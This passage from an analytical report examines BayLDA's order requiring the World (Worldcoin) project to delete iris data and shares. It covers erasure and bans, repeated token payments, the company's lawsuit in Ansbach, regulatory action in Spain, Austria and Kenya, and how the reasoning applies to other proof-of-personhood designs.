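Even if the law allowed it, the query would have to reach many services. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) lists Zoom, DocuSign, Tinder, Okta, Shopify and VanEck among the companies with new or expanded integrations in April 2026. Services that join later are less of a problem, because a service cannot have blocked a World ID it never received. Bans issued after deletion are more serious. A user could spam a forum and request deletion the same day, before anyone has blocked her. If the forum banned her a week later, it would be blocking a nullifier she no longer uses.

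Bans can also be temporary, so the Foundation would have to ask again later or keep the data longer than necessary. If a service reported a ban by mistake or imposed one unfairly, the user's iris data would remain in storage. BayLDA did not say how the user could challenge this.

The query also reduces privacy. Each service receives a different nullifier so that services cannot combine their records on the same person. To query every service, someone has to assemble all of a user's nullifiers, presumably with the help of her phone, which holds the private key. Whoever collects the answers learns which services have blocked her, and these may include a dating app. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that none of her nullifiers is on a blocklist without revealing them, but BayLDA did not discuss the design.

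The system has also changed since the decision. World ID 4.0, released in April 2026, uses single-use nullifiers, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. A service can report a block only if it has a lasting identifier to block. It may still have one, because Tools for Humanity's *Privacy Policy* (2026) says a service can receive proof that a user has not performed a particular action before. If a forum treats opening an account as such an action, it could keep the nullifier from when the account was opened.

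### Old IDs and repeated payments

BayLDA's point that a returning user has only one ID at a time holds only if the old ID stops working. If the old ID still worked, someone could register, delete her iris data and register again until she had ten valid IDs, which the system is meant to prevent. Annett, Keagle and Giordano, writing for the US National Defense University, see a similar tension, in that the permanence of biometric data may help prevent fraud but limits cancellation and revocation.

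Revoking an ID seems technically possible. A copy of the project's white paper published by World DAO lists revocation and expiry among the building blocks of proof of personhood, and Coinlive reports that World ID 4.0 lets users replace and revoke their keys. These functions concern keys and do not erase iris data. If a user had her iris data deleted, the Foundation would have to make sure she also gave up the World ID issued for those data. Otherwise she could hand in a worthless ID bought from someone else and keep her own. The Foundation says it does not link iris codes to World IDs, which would make this difficult to check. The user's phone might supply the link, since it now stores a signed copy of her iris code and its shares.

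Repeated payments are a separate problem, because a person can collect them one after another without ever having two valid IDs. BayLDA thought that people would not regard this as a suitable source of income at a token price of about USD 2, as long as they could not register again immediately (paragraph 594). But the incentive also depends on how many tokens each registration pays. If the payment were 20 tokens, for example, each new registration would bring in USD 40, which is a lot of money in some countries, and the token price can rise. The authority blacked out the text after this passage in the published decision, so outsiders cannot check whether it addressed these points.

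To enforce a waiting period before someone can rejoin, the Foundation would have to keep her iris data after she has asked for its deletion, because the software could not otherwise recognize her. The GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay". A short wait might be acceptable, but the longer it is, the more it resembles the storage without consent that BayLDA prohibited. The project could avoid this problem by instead paying small amounts over time and nothing extra for signing up, so that leaving and rejoining would bring no profit.

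### The "unverify" option and the current rules

The Foundation briefly offered deletion. In April 2024, The Block's *Worldcoin iris codes can be deleted upon request* reported that users could "unverify" their World ID. The ID became invalid on request, but the project would delete the iris code only after a six-month "cool-off" period. Users who signed up again therefore couldn't hold two valid IDs, and the delay made repeated payments much slower to collect. The delay also gave services time to report late bans, although a banned user could still return after six months.

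The Foundation later told BayLDA that the option had been available from 2 April to 8 May 2024 (paragraph 74). Even the earliest request could not have completed the cool-off period before October. The option ended when the project switched to shares. The project said at the time that it had deleted the iris codes, according to The Block's *Worldcoin seeks to set 'new standard' in data protection* (2024). The Foundation did not consider the shares personal data, so it saw no duty to delete them. It had converted the stored codes into shares during the switch, and BayLDA did not record whether these included the codes of people waiting for deletion.

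BayLDA could not verify that the option worked. It also held that an option the Foundation offered voluntarily would not have changed the result, because the Foundation could withdraw it at any time (paragraph 570). The option was in fact short-lived, which supports this reasoning. Users need a right to erasure that does not depend on the project's current design.

The company's current policies still treat the shares as anonymous. Tools for Humanity's *Biometric Data Retention Policy* (2026), in force since January 2026, states that the Orb deletes its data after sending them to the user's phone and that "you alone have a copy of your personal data". The privacy policy of July 2026 lets users delete personal data in the app's settings and refers them to a help article for details. It also says that universities and other parties store the shares for the uniqueness check, but it does not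 treat this as keeping personal data.

Neither policy provides for erasing the shares or mentions a waiting period. A user can therefore delete the copy on her phone while the shares remain with the operators. If she later tried to register at an Orb as a new person, the software should still recognise her.

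## The company's reply, the appeal and the effect on other systems

The company rejected the decision as soon as BayLDA announced it. On its blog, it said the findings concerned "outdated operations and technologies", according to BeInCrypto's *German Regulator Orders Worldcoin to Delete User Iris Scans*. Damien Kieran, then chief privacy officer of Tools for Humanity, also said the decision rested on processes the company had abandoned, and that it now split each iris code into three pieces, Biometric Update reported. By this account, the project deleted the old iris codes in May 2024 and has held only anonymous data since. The company wanted a court to decide whether its privacy technology meets the EU's legal definition of anonymisation, according to Euronews.

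ID Tech reported that the company also objected to a test of anonymisation that requires absolute certainty. Recital 26 does not require absolute certainty, but the objection does not address BayLDA's argument that the Foundation could recombine the shares without much effort.

Kieran told Euronews that BayLDA's president, Michael Will, "is stuck between a rock and a hard place". Kieran thought Will rated the technology highly but was under a lot of pressure as head of a lead authority, though he said he did not want to put words in Will's mouth. The decision gives this guess a little support, because BayLDA accepted that SMPC could protect iris codes well enough. Will told DL News that the project "still has to do some homework" but did not have to stop operating in the EU.

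### Whether the order concerns only old technology

The company's description fits the reprimand for plain-text storage and, if the Foundation really did delete the iris codes, the points on those codes. It does not fit points X to XVII, which concern the shares. Shares were the project's current method when it answered BayLDA's last questions in October 2024, and point X requires the Foundation to delete all shares it collected or generated up to 13 December. Half of the threatened penalty payments, EUR 220,000, are for breaches of the points on shares.

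The company's argument is stronger if it means that BayLDA examined a system with two sets of shares, not the three-way system that followed. Whether the order covers the newer system depends on the wording of each point. Point X applies by date and does not specify a version. Point XII, on consent, requires the Foundation to comply with both Article 6 and Article 9 of the GDPR. The Article 6 requirement applies only insofar as the Foundation still processes the shares essentially as BayLDA described in its findings, while the Article 9 requirement has no such condition. A redesign could therefore release the Foundation from the Article 6 requirement, but the Foundation would still need explicit consent for as long as it uses shares to recognise people.

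If the project re-split the shares it held in December 2024 for a newer system, the new shares were created after the period in point X, although the eye scans behind them fall within it. The order's purpose suggests that the Foundation would have to delete these shares too, because otherwise it could avoid deletion by reformatting its database.

The order also applies only to processing "in the context of the activities" of Worldcoin Europe GmbH, the Munich subsidiary. In March 2024 the companies told BayLDA that the system would be fundamentally different without the subsidiary, and by April 2024 the subsidiary had made 134 contributions to the project's public code. But it is not among the reported operators of the newest system. If it now does much less, the Foundation could argue that the order no longer covers future processing of data from users outside Europe. That argument would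 not apply to the old shares, nor to users in the EU, since the GDPR also binds organisations abroad that offer services to people there.

### The lawsuit in Ansbach

The company's lawsuit, which English-language reports call an appeal, is the first judicial review of the decision. The decision allows one month to sue in the Administrative Court of Ansbach, the town where BayLDA is based. Press reports on 19 December said that the company had already appealed, but BayLDA (2024) wrote in its German press release that day that the company had announced it would sue. BayLDA's activity report of March 2025 confirms that it did. The report identifies the claimant only as "the company", presumably the Foundation, to which the order is addressed.

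According to the same report, the company's lawsuit asks for a review of the fundamental questions, in particular deletion and the security of the processing. These go beyond anonymisation, which the company stressed in public. The court has to decide whether BayLDA's order is lawful, not whether to certify a technology, so it could uphold the order on the two-party system without ruling on later versions.

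Two rules keep the order from taking effect while the appeal is pending. Under section 80 of Germany's Code of Administrative Court Procedure, a court action against an official order normally suspends it. An authority can prevent this by ordering immediate enforcement and giving reasons in writing, but none of the 36 points in the Worldcoin order does so. The order's deadlines also start only when the decision becomes definitive.

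The difference would matter if the Foundation lost in Ansbach and appealed to the Bavarian Higher Administrative Court. Under section 80b of the same code, the suspension can lapse a few months after a defeat at first instance, even though the case continues. The Foundation's deadlines would still not start, because the decision would not yet be definitive. A further appeal to the Federal Administrative Court may also be possible, and any of these courts can refer GDPR questions to the CJEU, which would add to the delay.

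This seems inconsistent with BayLDA's description of the deletion as "a matter of great urgency" (paragraph 713). There is a good reason to delay the deletion, since if the Foundation won, it could restore the data only by scanning millions of people again. The halt on passive comparison is easier to reverse. BayLDA noted that German case law allows an authority to impose such a halt with immediate effect if the public interest is strong enough (paragraph 716), but it chose not to and did not explain why. An immediate halt would have left the project unable to detect repeat registrations, and BayLDA may have thought that too severe before a court had reviewed the case.

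The changes to the system since 2024 may also affect the outcome. German administrative courts usually judge an order by the facts at the time the authority issued it, but they tend to judge orders with continuing effect by the facts at the time of the hearing. The duty to obtain consent arguably has continuing effect, so the Foundation could try to rely on its newer system when challenging that part of the order. The reprimand concerns a closed period, so later improvements cannot affect it.

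BayLDA reported in March 2025 that the company had filed the lawsuit. This is the last confirmed information, and it is unclear whether the court has ruled since.

### What has changed in practice

So far the order seems to have changed little for users, since the project's policies still offer no way to erase the shares. BeInCrypto wrote that the case raised doubts about World's ability to operate in the EU, but the order does not forbid registrations, as Will confirmed to DL News. The Foundation could therefore keep scanning in Germany while the lawsuit was pending, though it is unclear how much it has done so.

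BayLDA took a firmer line on erasure in its March 2025 report than in the decision. It concluded that iris codes must *always* be deleted once a user withdraws consent, and conceded that this conflicts with World's aim of storing them permanently to ensure that each person registers only once. That wording allows no exception for people banned by a connected service, whose data BayLDA had earlier suggested the Foundation might keep.

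There is no sign yet of a decision on the matters that BayLDA reserved. The chapter on fines in its March 2026 report does not mention the project. The largest fine BayLDA imposed on a company in 2025 was in the mid-five-figure range. The chapter also mentions proceedings in the six-figure range that were close to completion, but does not name the parties. BayLDA closed four unnamed cross-border cases as lead authority in 2025, so it may have dealt with some complaints about World.

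Workload could be one reason for the silence. The authority had 43 staff positions in 2025 and received 9,746 complaints and requests for checks, 61% more than the year before. It blames much of the rise on people using AI tools to write complaints. From 2 April 2027, new EU rules will limit the handling of cross-border complaints to 15 months, or 27 in especially complex cases.

If the order becomes definitive, the penalty payments could exceed the EUR 440,000 threatened. BayLDA explains in the same report that it can repeat a penalty payment until the addressee complies. In one case it threatened penalty payments five times, for a total of EUR 66,000, against a business that had ignored a customer's request for information, and then also imposed fines of EUR 50,000.

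Even repeated payments look small compared with the value of the project's tokens. BayLDA noted that 25% of the 10 billion WLD tokens are set aside for the developers, investors and reserves (paragraph 736). At the price of about USD 2 that BayLDA used elsewhere, those tokens would be worth USD 5 billion on paper. The stronger threat is a fine for disobeying the order, which under the GDPR can reach EUR 20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

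### Spain and Austria

Spain's authority, the AEPD, acted faster than BayLDA because it used an emergency power under Article 66(1) of the GDPR, which lets a national authority bypass the lead authority for up to three months in exceptional and urgent cases. When the AEPD used this power in March 2024, Orbs had scanned some 400,000 people in Spain since the previous July, many of them in shopping centres, in return for cryptocurrency worth about USD 80. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin fights Spanish regulator's ban in court* cites El País for these figures.

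The company went to court and accused the AEPD of breaking EU law. Spain's National Court let the ban stand because it gave more weight to the general interest in data protection than to one company's interest. After the ban, Tools for Humanity announced age checks and a way to delete the iris code, according to the AEPD. The deletion option was presumably "unverify", which was available for five weeks. Even a short national ban may have given users more control, for a time, than the Bavarian order has given them so far.

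According to Letslaw's *German authority orders Worldcoin to delete iris data collected in Spain*, the company undertook on 4 June 2024 to stay out of Spain until BayLDA's final decision. The undertaking expired in December 2024 if "final" means the end of BayLDA's own procedure, but it still binds the company if "final" means a decision that nobody can challenge any more. It is unclear whether the company has resumed scanning in Spain.

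In Austria, the digital-rights group epicenter.works asked the data protection authority to follow the Spanish example by stopping World Network (Europe) GmbH from collecting iris, eye and face data and acting against further use of data already collected. The company appears to be the Munich subsidiary under a newer name. If so, the request came after the Bavarian decision. An emergency measure could protect people in Austria while the lawsuit continues, but only for three months, and the authority would have to show why the matter cannot wait.

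### The Kenyan judgment

Kenya's High Court ordered the deletion of Worldcoin data on 5 May 2025, in a case brought by the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation that litigates on constitutional rights. Justice Roselyne Aburili also prohibited the Foundation and its agents from collecting or processing more biometric data. The institute later welcomed the deletion in a statement.

The Kenyan ruling relied partly on failings that were not a factor in the Bavarian decision. The court found that Worldcoin had given misleading information when it registered under Kenya's data protection rules, according to CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. CIPIT adds that the project left out details of two processors, including the Worldcoin Foundation. In the Bavarian case, the Foundation is the controller. The judgment therefore gives little guidance on whether split iris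 codes are personal data, but it shows that a court can order deletion before a regulator finishes a technical investigation.

### What the reasoning would mean for other designs

BayLDA ruled on one system only. Its reasoning can nevertheless be applied to other ways of proving personhood, with results that depend on what the operator keeps about each user:

| Design | What the operator keeps | Explicit consent for storage | After a user's record is erased |
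|---|---|---|---|
| Central biometric database | A code for every user | Required | She can register again |
| Shares at independent institutions | Nothing itself; each institution keeps part of every code | Required if purpose is decisive, less clear if control is | She can register again |
| Matching on the user's device | No biometric data | Not needed, as the operator stores none | Nothing changes, but a second device may give her a second ID |
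| Credential based on a state document | A value derived from the document | Not required under Article 9 | She can register again, unless the operator may keep the value |

Under the order, an operator could still run a central database if it protected the codes properly, obtained valid explicit consent and erased a person's code on request. The same would hold for faces or palms, because BayLDA's argument depends on searching for one person among many, not on anything specific to the iris. However, the operator could not promise that nobody ever registers twice. BayLDA judged that setting up an erasure procedure would take little effort, since it requires little more than a contact channel and a team to review requests (paragraph 725). The greater effect is on the product, and BayLDA acknowledged that the order has "significant consequences" for its design.

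The most recent guidance for *shares at independent institutions* is a draft. The EDPB adopted the guidelines on anonymisation on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October, according to *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) on Inside Privacy, the blog of the law firm Covington. The article explains that data which are personal for a controller are also personal for its processor. A university that holds one share on the Foundation's behalf could not then rely on its own inability to identify anyone. It would first have to show that the shares are not personal data for the Foundation. That is hard if the Foundation can give the university instructions, the power BayLDA relied on.

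Under the draft guidelines, anonymising personal data also needs a legal basis if it serves a different purpose from the original one, and sensitive data need an exception under Article 9 as well. World's consent form separates active from passive comparison. If these are different purposes, the project would need explicit consent to split a user's code for storage, even if the resulting shares were anonymous. The Foundation could reply that both steps serve the single purpose of admitting each person once, but that would conflict with the distinction in its own form. The guidelines are not yet final, and they would not bind the court in Ansbach.

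*Matching on the device* avoids most of these problems by omitting the search. A phone can check that its holder is the person who registered, which makes an ID harder to sell or lend, but it cannot tell whether the same person has registered on another phone. The design can supplement a system that establishes uniqueness another way, and it is treated more favourably under BayLDA's distinction between verification and identification.

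A *credential based on a state document* relies on the state to establish that each holder is unique. For instance, the operator checks the digital signature on a passport chip and keeps a value computed from the passport number so that nobody can use the passport twice. That value is still personal data, because it singles out the holder, but it is not biometric. The operator could therefore rely on legitimate interest if it passed the tests that the Foundation failed. EU countries may also set their own conditions for using national identification numbers.

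BayLDA's proposal for banned users would work better here than it does for World ID, because the operator could keep a banned user's record without an exception under Article 9. But the design has the same gaps as the state documents it relies on. Someone with two nationalities can hold two passports, a renewed passport usually has a new number, and people without papers cannot take part.
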